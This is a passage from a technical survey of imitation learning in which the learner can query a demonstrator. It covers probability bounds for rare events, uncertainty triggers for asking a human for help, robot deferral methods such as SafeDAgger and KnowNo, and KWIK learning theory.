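With two actions, w = 1/2 and α = 0.1, s is 2 × (48 + 12) × 1,000 = 120,000. For ten steps, Q is the cube root of 100 × 120,000, or 229. This is useless as a limit on queries, since there are only ten steps. Setting x = 1 in the inequality gives p = e⁻²²⁹, which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The slightly weaker printed formula falls below 1 at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so Theorem 5 limits only events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below that. Getting x down to one in a thousand requires p below about 10⁻⁹⁹⁷. The theorem gives no limit for ten discounts in a row, where p = 10⁻²⁰.

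The one-step inequality alone gives a far better bound. Since θ is never more than 1, each factor is at most 2, so ten steps can multiply the probability of an event by at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Ten discounts in a row therefore have a probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁷ while E holds. Theorem 5 gives a tighter bound only when Q is less than t × ln 2, which takes about 3s steps, or 360,000 in this case. By then, both bounds limit only events with p below about 10 to the power −108,000.

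Part of the weakness comes from s. In the two-model case, one answer usually settles which model is right, and the expected sum of the cubes of θ is 0.96 rather than 120,000. With 0.96 in place of s, the inequality would begin to limit events at p of about 1%. But even then it would allow x for ten discounts in a row to be as high as about 0.0015, because the proof has to allow for the possibility that all the unusual querying falls within the rare event.

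The more practical gap is that Theorem 5 covers only histories in which E holds. At the first step of the two-model case, the imitator queries with probability 0.98, and the representative offers a discount with probability 0.01. If both happen, the frugal model leaves the top set and only the lavish model remains, so the imitator never asks again and offers discounts 99% of the time. Ten discounts in a row then happen in about 0.9% of runs. The one-step inequality bounds the probability of this at 10⁻¹⁷ while E holds, so nearly all of the 0.9% comes from runs where E fails.

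To bound the overall probability of an event, we have to add the chance that E fails, which is at most α/w. Here α/w is 20%, and the true figure is 1%. However rare the event is for the demonstrator, these theorems cannot bound its overall probability below α/w. A bound of one in a billion therefore requires an α a billion times smaller than w, and each tenfold reduction in α multiplies s by a thousand.

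These bounds are loose except for events that the demonstrator would never cause. For those events, x is zero whatever s and t are, so the chance that the imitator ever causes one is at most α/w. In the simulated travel agency, α/w is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so if a client insists on a Michelin star every time, the chance that the imitator ever sends that client to a restaurant without one is at most about five in a billion. This guarantee follows from Theorem 2 and the minimum rule, without Theorem 5.

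### What recorded data can guarantee without queries

Plain cloning from recorded episodes also has a guarantee about whole histories, and it is much tighter for ordinary events. Foster and colleagues start from the fact that the logarithmic losses on the steps of an episode add up to the loss on the whole episode, apart from a term that depends only on the environment. Minimising this loss therefore selects the model that gives the recorded whole episodes the highest probability.

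They measure the result by the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum over all histories of (√P − √Q)², where P and Q are the two probabilities of the history. It lies between 0 and 2 and, unlike the KL divergence, is the same in both directions. Suppose the cloner has N candidate models, the demonstrator is one of them, and there are n independent recorded episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance between the cloner's and the demonstrator's distributions over episodes is at most

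2 × ln(N/δ) / n.

The bound does not depend on the length of the episode, and it holds even if the demonstrator chooses at random. With 531,441 models (as many as the travel agency has), δ = 1% and 10,000 episodes, the squared distance is at most 0.0036. The probability that an imitator trained on the recordings causes an event in a given episode is then at most 0.36% if the demonstrator never causes it, and at most about 2.5% if she causes it 1% of the time. Theorem 5 gives no comparable bound for a 1% event. For events that should never happen, the imitator that can ask has the better guarantee, because α/w covers a lifetime. Bringing 0.36% down to one in a million would take about 36 million recorded episodes, and that risk would still recur in every new episode.

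For a deterministic demonstrator, a short argument explains why errors do not compound in this analysis. Suppose the cloner acts, and its choices are compared at every step with what the demonstrator would have done. Until they first disagree, both take the same actions and see the same situations. The chance that they disagree at least once in an episode is therefore the same if the demonstrator acts instead. This lets Foster and colleagues measure the cloner's errors in the demonstrator's situations, where the data come from. If R is the most reward an episode can bring, the expected loss is at most R times the chance of any disagreement, because an episode can lose at most R however many mistakes follow the first.

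The guarantee depends on restarts and on the number of models, N. An agent that never restarts has only one episode, and with n = 1 the formula gives more than 2, the largest value the distance can take, so the bound is uninformative. If the demonstrator may follow a different rule at each of T steps, the logarithm of N grows in proportion to T, so the bound then depends on the length of the episode.

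Foster and colleagues also proved that in general no learner that queries during training can do better than cloning when the demonstrator's effort is measured in labelled episodes. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted labelled situations instead. For a deterministic demonstrator who is among the candidates, their learner lets its current policy act, picks one situation per run and asks what the demonstrator would do there. Its loss is proportional to uT divided by the number of answers, where u, as in the bound for DAgger, is the loss from recovering from one wrong action. For cloning from the same number of recorded actions, R replaces u. Querying therefore takes less effort than cloning for the same loss if a live answer takes less than about R/u times the effort of a recorded action, which is 200 times for R = 1,000 and u = 5. On several simulated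 robot tasks, the learner did as well as cloning or better with half as many labels.

### When no model fits the demonstrator

All the guarantees so far assume that the demonstrator is among the candidates. Cohen and colleagues suggest that their result may still hold if this assumption is slightly wrong. They argue, without proof, that if the best available approximation of the demonstrator rarely causes some bad event, then the imitator plausibly rarely causes it either.

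Results for cloning give reason for doubt. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) constructed cases where the cloner's candidates do not include the demonstrator, but one is within a squared Hellinger distance of ε² of the demonstrator over whole episodes of T steps. Minimizing logarithmic loss instead selects a candidate whose distance is of order ε² × T. With ε² = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, that is roughly 0.1 instead of 0.0001. In the worst case, the cloner learns nothing useful.

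In the simplest case, a model matches the demonstrator perfectly except that it gives probability zero to something she does once in a million steps. The first time she does it, the model's loss becomes infinite, so a much worse model that never gave anything probability zero now has a lower loss. Bayes' rule would also set the nearly perfect model's posterior probability to zero, so the imitator of Cohen and colleagues would discard it for good. Whether the imitator's queries would make up for this is an open question.

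Rohatgi and colleagues found that the data contain enough information to avoid the growth with T. A known statistical method can extract it, but the method requires a search that is impractical for large models. For any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including methods that query during training, they proved that the factor must grow at least in proportion to T. They also showed how to keep the logarithmic loss from doing worse than this, but part of their remedy needs the demonstrator's probabilities at each step, which a language model acting as the demonstrator can supply but the travel agent who chooses by intuition cannot.

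Queries can help in another way when the learner only has to match the demonstrator's results. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) proved that a learner that queries during training needs only the demonstrator's value function among its candidates, not her policy. The value function gives the total reward to expect after each action in each situation, and it can be much simpler than the policy. For example, a representative may choose among equally good phrasings by habits that no model captures, but all of them have the same value. Viano, Moulin and colleagues also proved that no learner can rely on the value function this way from recorded data alone without further assumptions. In their experiments, their method's advantage over cloning and DAgger was greatest when the learner's neural network was much smaller than the demonstrator's.

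This learner matches the demonstrator's expected reward but may not visit the same situations. Its guarantee therefore does not cover rare events that the reward does not reflect, the kind Theorem 5 addresses.

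## Which uncertainty should trigger a question

All the guarantees for an imitator that can ask questions depend on it asking at the right steps. It can be unsure of the next action for two reasons, and only one of them makes the demonstrator's answer useful.

Suppose a sales representative ends every email with either "Best wishes" or "Kind regards". One imitator has watched her write 1,000 emails, in which she used each phrase about half the time and followed no pattern. Another imitator has just started working with her colleague and has two equally weighted models of him, one that always writes "Best wishes" and one that always writes "Kind regards". Both imitators should give each phrase a 50% chance of ending the next email. But one email from the colleague will show which phrase he uses, while another thousand from the representative won't make her next choice any easier to predict.

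Uncertainty about the colleague is epistemic, meaning that more data removes it. Uncertainty about the representative is aleatoric, because it comes from randomness in her choices. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) explain in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the field long treated uncertainty as almost the same thing as probability, and was slow to separate the two kinds until safety requirements made the difference matter.

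### Four triggers on the same numbers

A trigger is a rule for deciding, from the models' predictions, whether to ask the demonstrator. Four common triggers all use the models' weights and the probability each model gives to each action. Let m(a) be the weighted average of the models' probabilities for action a.

Entropy measures how spread out the average prediction is. It is minus the sum over actions of m(a) × log₂ m(a), which comes to one bit for a 50/50 prediction and zero for a certain one. Mutual information between model and action removes the part of the entropy that the models already have individually:

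mutual information = entropy of the average − weighted average of the models' entropies.

Expected information gain is the average number of bits that one answer from the demonstrator would reveal about which model is right. Ensemble variance, computed over a group of models for the same task, is the weighted average of (p(a) − m(a))², where p(a) is one model's probability for action a and m(a) is the weighted average of the models' probabilities for a. Cohen and colleagues' imitator uses θ. To compute it, take the lowest probability that any of the imitator's most plausible models gives each action, add these up over all actions, and subtract the sum from one.

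The table applies all four to pairs of models that choose between left and right.

| Case | Predictions (left/right) | Weights | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Variance | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50/50 and 50/50 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rivals | 100/0 and 0/100 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Slight disagreement | 60/40 and 40/60 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
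| Lone dissenter | 100/0 and 0/100 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Shared error | 100/0 and 100/0 (truth 0/100) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an imitator knows that the demonstrator flips a fair coin between two actions. Its predictions then have the same entropy as when it has two equally likely models that each predict a different action with certainty. An imitator that asks whenever entropy is high will keep asking the coin-flipping demonstrator forever and learn nothing from the answers. Under the minimum rule, the imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models gives it, and asks with the remaining probability. It therefore flips the coin itself in the first case and asks only in the second, where one answer shows which model is right.

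By step 1,000 of the simulated travel agency run that Cohen and colleagues printed, the best-supported models of the demonstrator's choices had entropies of about 3.7, 1.8 and 2.8 bits for the three clients, because she deliberately varies her recommendations. An entropy trigger set at one bit would have sent her nearly all of the roughly 12,300 decisions in a run, while the minimum rule sent her 487.

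Mutual information and variance also handle the coin flip and the rivals correctly, but both are close to zero for the lone dissenter. An imitator that asks only when mutual information exceeds 0.1 bits could go left in that case, which the demonstrator would never do if the dissenter is the true model. Under the minimum rule, the imitator always asks there if α is at most 0.01.

The slight disagreement case has the same variance as the lone dissenter case, but its worst outcome is much milder. Under the minimum rule, the imitator asks one time in five. It needs about 85 answers to reduce the wrong model to a thousandth of the true model's weight, so the disagreement lasts for over 400 steps. With a trigger set at 0.05 bits of mutual information, the imitator would never ask, so the weights would stay equal and the average prediction would stay at 50/50 even though the truth is 60/40.

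None of the four formulas accounts for how bad a mistake would be. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, describes the best rule when the losses are known, which is to hand a decision to the expert when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. Suppose a wrong turn has a loss of 10, a question has a loss of 1 and the expert is always right. In the rivals case, the expected loss from acting is 5, so asking is better. In the lone dissenter case, it is 0.1, so acting is better. If a wrong turn has a loss of 1,000 instead, the expected loss from acting in the lone dissenter case rises to 10, so asking is better.

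The minimum rule asks the demonstrator when even one model disagrees with the rest, whether a mistake would be minor or serious. This wastes the demonstrator's time when mistakes are minor, but it suits designers who cannot say in advance which actions are dangerous. Weighing the expected harm of a mistake against the burden of asking covers only one decision at a time, so it leaves out what the imitator would learn from the answer for later steps.

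### Models that agree and are wrong

In the shared error case, both models predict left with certainty but the demonstrator would go right. All four formulas give zero, and the error cannot be detected from the predictions. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) concludes more generally that people cannot judge from a model's uncertainty alone whether to trust it, and need to check its predictions against outside evidence.

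More models do not necessarily help. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) asked a language model the same multiple-choice question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt, and used the frequency of each answer as its probability. In some scenarios, none of the 20 runs chose the correct option, so its estimated probability was zero.

A small α protects the imitator from shared errors only if the true model is on its list of models. If it might not be, the imitator also needs to ask some questions that do not depend on those models. The original version of DAgger does this by handing control to the demonstrator at random, with a probability that shrinks from round to round. Asking at random on a constant 1% of steps would expose a persistent error after about 100 steps on average, but it would stop a single disastrous action only 1% of the time.

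### Triggers for robots, 2016 to 2023

Roboticists have mostly built triggers from neural networks and tested them on tasks that restart. SafeDAgger, introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016), trains a small extra network to predict the imitator's errors directly. The imitator steers a simulated racing car from camera images, and the demonstrator is a rule-based controller that is given the other cars' exact positions. The extra network takes the imitator's internal activations as input and predicts whether the imitator's steering angle would differ from the demonstrator's by more than a threshold. When it predicts a larger difference, the demonstrator drives.

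With this help, an imitator that had trained only on recorded driving completed its test laps perfectly. The demonstrator drove 7.1% of the time on empty roads and 10.8% in traffic. The imitator then trained further on only the situations that the extra network had flagged. After three rounds it drove perfectly without help, and it improved much faster than an imitator trained with ordinary DAgger.

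An error predictor can catch some shared errors because it learns from cases in which the imitator and the demonstrator differed. But it does not separate the imitator's errors from the demonstrator's randomness. If a demonstrator steers hard left or hard right at random, any single prediction is often far from her choice, so the error predictor learns to trigger a question every time, as an entropy trigger would.

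*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) instead uses the disagreement among several networks trained on the same data. The imitator takes the networks' average action only if the variance of their actions is below a threshold (the "doubt rule") and the average is close enough to the demonstrator's action (the "discrepancy rule").

On a simulated pendulum, they adjusted the thresholds so that each rule, used alone, let the imitator act in the same number of states. The doubt rule allowed states close to the training data. The discrepancy rule allowed scattered states, some of them dangerous, where the networks matched the demonstrator by chance. On a simulated running robot, the doubt rule produced a better imitator for the same loss of performance during training.

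Menda and colleagues acknowledge that the doubt rule also has a flaw, since it allows errors of any size in familiar states. The discrepancy rule limits these errors, but it has to compare the imitator's action with the demonstrator's, which means asking her anyway. Menda and colleagues also concede that familiar states are not always safe. Some tasks require the demonstrator to pass close to danger often, so the networks' doubt is low there because they have plenty of data.

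Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, studied when a request for help should end. SafeDAgger uses one threshold to both start and end requests, so the imitator often takes control back too early and soon asks again. LazyDAgger hands control to the person when the predicted difference between the robot's action and the person's exceeds a threshold. It returns control only when the actual difference, which the robot can measure while the person is in control, falls below a lower threshold.

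In ten attempts per method at smoothing, aligning and folding a piece of fabric with a real robot, LazyDAgger succeeded eight times, SafeDAgger twice and plain cloning never. LazyDAgger also handed control back and forth much less often than SafeDAgger. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot did not ask for help even though its action was far from the supervisor's. Changing when help ends cannot fix that, and LazyDAgger and SafeDAgger use the same kind of error predictor to decide when help begins.

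Ren and colleagues took a different approach with KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A language model proposes four next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a confidence score. These scores may be badly wrong, so the developers correct them with a statistical method called conformal prediction.

They first collect 400 example scenarios and record the model's confidence in the correct option of each. For a target success rate of 85%, they set the cutoff at the confidence that 341 of the 400 correct options reach. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that meets the cutoff. If exactly one remains, it acts, and otherwise it asks a person to choose. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the examples, its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in a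 joint ranking by confidence. It therefore meets the cutoff with probability at least 341/401, or 85%. (Ren and colleagues also adjust the cutoff to allow for an unlucky set of examples.)

The argument holds even when the confidence scores are poor, but the robot then asks more often. In a kitchen task, KnowNo reached its 85% target with two language models, but it asked in 67% of scenarios with one and 86% with the other. On a real robot arm sorting toy food, with a target of 75%, it chose the right plan 76% of the time and asked at 58% of steps. A simpler rule that used the same scores without the correction needed help at 72% of steps to match that success rate, and a robot that never asked was right 41% of the time.

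KnowNo limits shared errors by checking the model against correct answers before use. But its guarantee is an average over scenarios, so the 15% where it may fail could include the worst ones. For tasks with several steps, each example is a whole task, scored by the model's lowest confidence at any step. The method therefore needs many independent tasks from the same distribution, which an imitator in an environment that never restarts does not have.

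KnowNo does not distinguish between the two uncertainties either. If the model gives 50% to each of two bowls, the robot asks which one to put in the microwave. This is correct for a robot that follows instructions, because the person wants a particular bowl and can name it. But if an imitator's demonstrator really picks bowls at random, the imitator can match that behavior perfectly by picking at random too, without asking.

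### Robots and language-model agents since 2025

EnsembleDAgger is still a standard point of comparison. *CubeDAgger* (2025) uses it as its baseline, and *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses it as the method in which the robot decides when to hand over control, rather than the person.

Other recent work looks for triggers that do not rely on the imitator's uncertainty. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) compares an uncertainty trigger with human judgement in simulated driving. The trigger once missed an imminent safety violation and once requested help while the car was driving correctly. The paper attributes these errors partly to the fixed threshold, which does not adapt as the imitator improves, and proposes learning when to ask instead.

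*Reward-DAgger* (2026) avoids recalibration in another way. A general-purpose model estimates the robot's progress on its task, and the robot asks for help according to how this estimate changes over two timescales. Progress depends on what has happened on the table, not on which network produced the actions, so the same trigger can serve an imitator that keeps changing. The trigger can miss harm that does not slow the task, such as breaking one plate while clearing the others.

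In *When to ASK* (2026), a learning agent gets help from a small or medium-sized language model instead of a person. The agent estimates its uncertainty by running its network several times with random parts switched off, and consults the language model if the results differ too much. Questions then take up no human time, but the agent depends on a helper that may be wrong.

Language-model agents can also ask the user a question. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* distinguishes this from handing over a decision, because an agent that asks for clarification stays in control. A clarifying question can remove uncertainty that counts as aleatoric, since neither more training data nor a search tool would reveal what this user wants. But asking users for facts they may not know tries their patience without helping.

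*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent score its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in the action. Before each action, the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open. A rating of 0.5 means that it would be guessing at a preference the user probably has but did not mention. If the rating reaches a threshold, the agent must ask.

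Such ratings are useful only if they predict real mistakes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gave language models instructions to place pieces, some of which were easy to confuse with others. All three models tested with images asked more often when their stated beliefs were more spread out, and nearly all their questions named the confusing piece. But the entropy of those beliefs predicted wrong placements too weakly to be a reliable trigger for questions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked so rarely that the researchers could not tell whether their questions came at the right moments.

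### Teaching a network to separate the two

Mutual information and variance need several models. If a single network outputs 50/50, the demonstrator may be random, or the network may not have learned what the demonstrator does. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) found a way to distinguish these cases with one network. They train it on pairs of independent answers to the same question and let it see one answer while it predicts the other, which they call cheating.

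Once a network has learned that the sales representative picks her phrase at random, seeing one of her choices leaves its prediction for the other at 50/50. Her colleague always uses the same phrase, and a network that has learned this but not which phrase it is can predict "Best wishes" with certainty after seeing it once. The amount of cheating therefore measures what the network had not yet learned.

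The covariance of the two predicted answers measures this. It is the probability that both answers are "Best wishes" minus the square of the probability that a given answer is. For the representative, this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and for the colleague it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. These are the variances in the table for the coin flip and the rivals, but here a single network produces them. In tests on ambiguous images, artificial language and navigation with a limited view, Johnson and colleagues' method estimated the gaps in a model's knowledge better than earlier techniques.

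Higher-order calibration extends this idea by training on more than two answers per question. With two answers, the network can learn the average and variance of the probabilities it considers possible, and each further answer adds one more moment of their distribution. The network could then tell whether one probability is far from the rest or all of them differ slightly, even when the variance is the same.

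Getting two independent answers to the same question is difficult. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) points out that the vast majority of datasets contain one answer per question. A network trained on those can estimate its total uncertainty but cannot divide it into epistemic and aleatoric parts without further assumptions. The problem is worse for an imitator in a world that never restarts, because no history occurs twice. The developers would have to ask the demonstrator for two independent choices at the same moment, and she would remember the first when making the second.

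### Is the distinction well defined?

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty breaks down, especially for agents that talk to users. One of their examples is the rivals case, where only two models remain plausible. Under definitions based on disagreement, such as mutual information, epistemic uncertainty is then as high as possible. Under definitions based on how many models are still plausible, it is almost zero, because the data have already ruled out countless others. A trigger that used the second kind of definition would let the imitator act without asking just when a single answer would settle which model is right.

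They also cite measurements on neural networks in which the estimates of the two uncertainties had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The two estimates therefore ranked inputs in a similar order, so a trigger that uses the "epistemic" estimate may ask about randomness almost as often as an entropy trigger does.

Their third argument is that uncertainty can change from reducible to irreducible over time. A chatbot's uncertainty about the user's wishes is reducible while it can still ask a follow-up question, but becomes irreducible once it decides to stop asking. The label therefore depends on the chatbot's plans as well as on the world.

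*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* objects that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities. For example, they treat mutual information as the amount of uncertainty that unlimited data would remove, but it is only an estimate of that amount, and often a poor one. Suppose a model considers every bias of a coin equally likely. Before the first toss, its entropy is 1 bit and its mutual information is 0.28 bits. Unlimited data will remove the whole bit if the coin always lands heads, and none of it if the coin is fair.

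The paper nevertheless explains why mutual information works well for choosing which data to collect. Mutual information is closer to how much the model will learn about its parameters from the next answer than to how much it will learn about its predictions from all future answers. Deciding when to ask also depends on the value of the next answer, which is a point in favour of using mutual information as the trigger.

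Kirchhof and colleagues themselves give the fullest reply to their position. They agree that the terms are still useful for training models, particularly for choosing which examples to ask about, as long as researchers define them precisely. *JUCAL* (2026) keeps the distinction and calibrates both kinds of uncertainty together for classification tasks, but concedes that measuring an additional feature can reduce "irreducible" uncertainty.

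*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. A coin toss looks like pure chance, but someone who knew the coin's exact motion could predict it better. The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is therefore clear only within a chosen model of the situation. For Cohen and colleagues' imitator, the list of candidates and the recorded history provide that model. Differences between candidates are epistemic, and randomness within the true candidate is aleatoric.

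This answer fails if the true demonstrator is not on the list. Suppose a representative offers a discount exactly when an order has more than ten items, but every candidate offers discounts at some fixed rate. After enough orders, the candidates in the top set agree on a rate of, say, 40%. The imitator then stops asking and gives discounts at random, so many small orders get one and many large orders do not. The representative's choices look random only because no candidate can express her rule. Researchers disagree about whether to call this misfit aleatoric or epistemic, but θ is zero either way.

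### Several people answering in turn

A demonstrator who is on call around the clock is usually a team, but the imitator treats the team as one person. Suppose Ann always offers a discount, Ben never does, and they work on alternate days. If the record shows neither the date nor who is on duty, and every candidate model offers discounts with a fixed probability, the imitator can't distinguish the team from one person who decides by flipping a coin. The top models settle on a 50% chance of a discount, and the imitator stops asking.

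The imitator matches how often the team offers discounts, but not the pattern. If twenty clients write in a day, Ann and Ben treat them all alike. An imitator that flips a coin for each client would treat all twenty alike only about once in 524,000 days. Adding more candidate policies to the imitator's list can fix this. Policies may depend on the whole history, so one candidate might repeat the previous choice 19 times out of 20. That candidate would soon have more posterior weight than those with fixed discount rates.

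Averaging makes the problem more dangerous. If one driver always passes an obstacle on the left and another always passes it on the right, networks trained to minimise squared error will all learn the average, which is to drive straight at the obstacle. Because the networks agree, the ensemble's variance is close to zero and the doubt rule is not triggered. Menda and colleagues assume that the demonstrator mainly has one preferred action in each situation, which rules out this case.

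Paired answers can also mislead. If Ann gives both answers to one question and Ben gives both answers to the next, each answer predicts its partner perfectly, and the covariance is 0.25. More of the same data then appears likely to reduce the network's uncertainty, but the uncertainty remains because the network's input doesn't include who is answering. To measure the team's randomness correctly, the developers would have to pick a person at random for each answer separately.

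The guarantees of Cohen and colleagues apply to the team as a whole. If one plant operator in ten would wrongly open a valve in some situation, the team opens it 10% of the time, and an imitator that has learned this will open it just as often without asking. The theorems about whole histories may also not apply if the duty passes to the next person after each query. The answer then depends on how many queries came before, so the demonstrator is no longer fair in the sense that Theorems 4 and 5 require.

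Developers can avoid much of this by recording who is on duty at every step, whether or not the imitator asks. The candidate models can then predict Ann and Ben separately, so the differences between them no longer look random. The record also lets the imitator ask more when a new colleague joins the rota, because the top models will disagree about that person while still agreeing about Ann.

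## Learners that may say "I don't know" or buy a label

A query keeps the imitator from making a mistake at that step and also gives it an example to learn from. Learning theorists have studied questions to a teacher since at least the 1980s, but most of their models keep only one of these benefits. In some, the learner may not make mistakes and is judged by how many questions it asks. In others, it must act first and can then request the right answer, called a label. Comparing these models with the imitator shows how much of its querying is needed for its guarantee and how much comes from a loose proof.

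### No wrong predictions

In *Knows What It Knows* (2008), Li, Littman and Walsh defined KWIK learning, named after the title's initials. An adversary picks one function from a list that the learner has, then presents situations in any order. Each time, the learner either predicts the function's value or answers "don't know" and sees the value, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate prediction fails the whole run, and the chance of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The theory bounds the number of "don't know" answers. Because the order is arbitrary, the situations can depend on what the learner did earlier, as they do for an imitator.

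The motivating example for KWIK learning is a program that repeatedly crosses a network by one of three paths and must find the cheapest. It tries the middle path, which costs 13, and fits a simple formula to the costs it has seen. The formula predicts a cost of 14 for each of the other two paths, so the program keeps taking the middle path forever, although the top path costs 12. A KWIK learner would detect that the data do not determine the cost of one stretch of the top path, and would try that path.

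Li and colleagues give the enumeration algorithm for a finite list of candidate functions without noise. It predicts only when all the remaining functions agree. Otherwise it answers "don't know" and removes every function that the revealed value contradicts. In their example, a bar owner wants to predict fights, which happen whenever the instigator is present and the peacemaker is not, but doesn't know who those two people are.

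With three patrons, Dan, Eve and Flo, there are six ways to assign the two roles. Suppose Eve is the instigator and Flo the peacemaker.

| Evening | In the bar | Assignments predicting a fight | Assignments predicting none | Outcome | Assignments left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dan | 2 | 4 | No fight | 4 |
| 2 | Dan and Eve | 1 | 3 | Fight | 1 |

The enumeration algorithm answers "don't know" on both evenings and is certain from then on. The halving algorithm has to predict every time and follows the majority of the surviving functions. It is right on the first evening and wrong on the second.

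Each "don't know" removes at least one function, so a learner that starts with N functions says it at most N − 1 times. Each mistake by the halving algorithm removes at least half of the remaining functions, so it makes at most log₂ N mistakes, as Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) explain in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*. With ten patrons there are 90 assignments, so the limits are 89 "don't know" answers and six mistakes.

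Cohen and colleagues' imitator behaves exactly like the enumeration algorithm if its N models are deterministic and start with equal weights, and α is at most 1/N. Every surviving model is then in the top set, so the imitator queries whenever two of them disagree. Each query rules out at least one model, so with 1,000 models and two actions the imitator makes at most 999 queries. The bound from Theorem 1 with α = 1/1,000 is far looser, at 4.8 × 10¹³.

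The 999 itself is harder to reduce. If two surviving models disagree, either could be the true one, so a learner that acts without asking risks a mistake. In classification theory, the rule of requesting a label exactly when the surviving candidates disagree is called CAL. If the true model is among the candidates, no error-free classifier needs fewer labels than CAL, according to *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026).

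An extreme case is a lock with 20 two-way switches that opens at only one setting, so there are 1,048,576 possible functions. A learner that predicts "stays shut" until it is wrong makes one mistake. A KWIK learner may have to answer "don't know" 1,048,575 times, because any untried setting could be the right one. But the first learner's mistake comes at the one setting that opens the lock, much like the single catastrophe in Christiano's hard case.

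A learner has to say "I don't know" more often when outcomes are noisy. To estimate a coin's chance of heads to within ε, with at most a δ chance of failure, Li and colleagues' algorithm needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tosses, which is 1,060 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 1%. For N models that each give a probability for a yes-or-no outcome, the number of "don't know" answers is of order (N/ε²) × ln(N/δ). The learner asks whenever the models' predictions are too far apart, adds up each model's squared errors on those questions, and drops the models that do worse.

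This grows only slightly faster than N, while Theorem 1's limit grows like N⁴ when α is a fixed fraction of w. It is also a limit on the total number of questions. In exchange, the learner's probabilities can be wrong by up to ε forever. With ε = 0.01, it may assign a 1% probability to an action the demonstrator never takes, and if it acted on that estimate, it would take the action about once in a hundred steps. The imitator's minimum rule prevents this as long as the true model is in the top set.

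KWIK learning also assumes that the true function is on the list. Li and colleagues left the other case as an open problem.

### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum studied how many "don't know" answers a learner saves if it may make a few mistakes, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*. With one mistake allowed, their learner follows the majority if fewer than √N functions disagree with it, and otherwise answers "don't know". Each "don't know" removes at least √N functions, so the learner gives at most √N of these answers before the mistake. If the majority is wrong, fewer than √N functions survive, and the enumeration algorithm finishes with fewer than √N further "don't know" answers. The total is at most 2√N.

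If the learner may make k mistakes, the same idea limits it to at most (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) "don't know" answers. For a million functions, the limits are as follows.

| Mistakes allowed | Most "don't know" answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

Adjusting the threshold after every answer reduces the 2,000 to about 1,414, or √(2N). Sayedi and colleagues point out that this is the solution to an old puzzle, in which someone with two identical eggs has to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, they would have to go up floor by floor to be safe. A second egg allows larger jumps, just as a permitted mistake lets the learner act against a small minority.

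The general algorithm must track every function, but some lists of functions allow a faster method. Suppose a sales representative gives a discount when an order has at least one of certain features, and there are 20 possible features. The learner records which features it has settled. If an order has a feature known to earn a discount, the learner predicts a discount. If all the order's features are known not to matter, it predicts none. Otherwise, it predicts a discount if the order has two or more unsettled features and answers "don't know" if there is exactly one.

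A wrong prediction settles at least two features, because none of the order's features can earn a discount, while a "don't know" settles one. If the learner makes M mistakes, it therefore answers "don't know" at most 20 − 2M times. It never makes more than ten mistakes, whereas a learner that always predicts may make 20.

An imitator can't get these savings directly, because it sees the demonstrator's choice only when it queries. In the setting of Sayedi and colleagues, the learner sees the right answer after every prediction. An imitator that followed a wrong majority would not find out and could repeat the mistake indefinitely. Kosoy's rule, which also acts with the majority when the opposition is small, avoids this problem only by assuming that mistakes are harmless unless malign models cause them.

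### A teacher who steps in after a failure

In *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010), a teacher watches a reward-seeking agent act for a whole episode without asking anything. If the teacher has a better way of handling that episode, the teacher demonstrates it from the same starting point. The agent sees the actions, results and rewards and updates its model of the environment. In the theory, only demonstrations that improve on the agent's own performance by more than a set tolerance count against the agent, so it incurs no penalty when it outperforms its teacher.

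They proved that the number of such demonstrations grows only polynomially with the size of the problem if the environment belongs to a KWIK-learnable class. It does so too for every deterministic class that a learner can master with few mistakes, which includes the lock. In each episode, one of three things is likely to happen:

- The agent encounters something that its model predicts wrongly.
- The agent does about as well as the teacher.
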